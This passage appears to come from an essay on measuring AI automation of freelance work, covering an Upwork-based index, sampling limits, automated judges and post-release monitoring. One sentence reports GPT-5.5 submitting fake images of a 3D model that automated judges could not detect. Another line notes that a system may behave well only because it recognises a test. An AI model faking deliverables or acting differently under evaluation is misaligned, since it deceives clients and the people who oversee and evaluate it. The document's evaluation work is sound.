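These rates cover only some kinds of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues removed 21 of Upwork's 64 job categories, including work that requires physical labour, work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that is hard to judge on a web page, such as back-end programming. The final projects cover 23 categories. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that required talking to people, although much paid work consists of finding out what the client wants. Freelancers had to be willing and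 authorised to sell their past work, for $41 on average, so confidential projects are probably rare in the sample.

The index therefore represents freelance projects that one person can complete from a written brief and that others can judge from the files. For these projects, it avoids the worst of the selection problem because the work came from a market instead of a test designer. The completion times also match those of a random sample of Upwork jobs. Although the test projects are private and come from real use, their domains are not unseen, because the models have certainly trained on graphic design and data analysis in general.

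The sample is also fairly small. If the 240 projects were independent, the 95% interval around the 41.3% rate would be about ±6 percentage points. If outcomes within each of the 23 categories had a correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), the interval would widen to about ±9 points. The interval for a single new category would be much wider.

An employer's own tasks are another population. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, though Fable 5.2 had matched or beaten professionals on two-fifths of the freelance projects. Epoch's work may be harder for AI, or its standard may be stricter than a reasonable client's. Either way, the freelance rate would have been a poor guide to how the models did on Epoch's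 tasks.

Results like these go out of date quickly. Someone who still relied on the 2.5% in November 2026 would have underestimated the best published result by a factor of about 16. Anthropic reports only 17.9% for Fable 5.1, the version before Fable 5.2. Better models explain only part of the rise. In the July tests, a second agent inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. An automation rate therefore depends on the set-up and budget as well as the model, and a customer with a smaller budget may get a lower rate.

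The population of freelance projects is changing too. OpenAI and Upwork found that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. In an extreme case, clients might stop hiring freelancers for any project that AI can complete, and a new sample of projects would then give an automation rate near zero even though the system was as capable as before. The original 240 projects can still be used to measure progress on a fixed set of tasks, but they represent the market before these changes.

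A scoring method can also fail to carry over to new models. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human judges with automated ones that it had calibrated on older models. The automated judges were accurate for those models, but on newer ones they overstated GPT-5.5's rate by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about two and a half. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model itself.

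### Monitoring after release

Once a system is in use, each new customer can serve as a held-out unit. Before release, the developer records the error it expects in the next domain and the limit for that error. When a customer starts using the system, people score a random sample of its outputs, with the customer's permission, and the developer compares the error with the recorded limit. Since the outputs come from real work, the system is also less likely to be behaving well only because it recognises a test.

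A developer can test exchangeability directly by comparing errors on new domains with errors on the tested ones. Suppose the developer tested 19 domains before release and has since scored 20 new ones in the same way. If all 39 are exchangeable, four or more of the new domains will have a higher error than the worst tested domain only about 6% of the time, and five or more will less than 3% of the time. If six do, the developer should conclude that deployment differs from the test and look at what those six domains have in common.

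The first customers may be as unrepresentative as Opower's first utilities. Firms that adopt a new system early probably have suitable tasks and staff who like to experiment. The developer should therefore report results by the quarter in which customers joined, and not assume that good early results will last. It should also track customers who stop using the system, because those who stay are probably the ones it works for.

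Random samples are good for estimating ordinary error but poor for finding attacks. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, a random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of containing one. Looking for attacks requires searching all requests for suspicious patterns, and the requests found this way cannot be used to estimate average error.

Monitoring also requires data on how customers use the model. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring. For companies that do not allow it to store their data, it plans to run automated monitoring on prompts and responses held in the customer's own infrastructure. Thirty days may be enough to detect misuse, but it is too short to learn whether a tax return passed an audit or a repaired program kept working for a year. To measure such outcomes, the developer would need some customers to report them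 later.

Customers' data are also valuable for training, so the developer should test the system on each new domain before training on any data from it, and should keep a random group of customers out of training. The developer can then test each new version on that group to see whether performance has also improved for customers whose data it never trained on.
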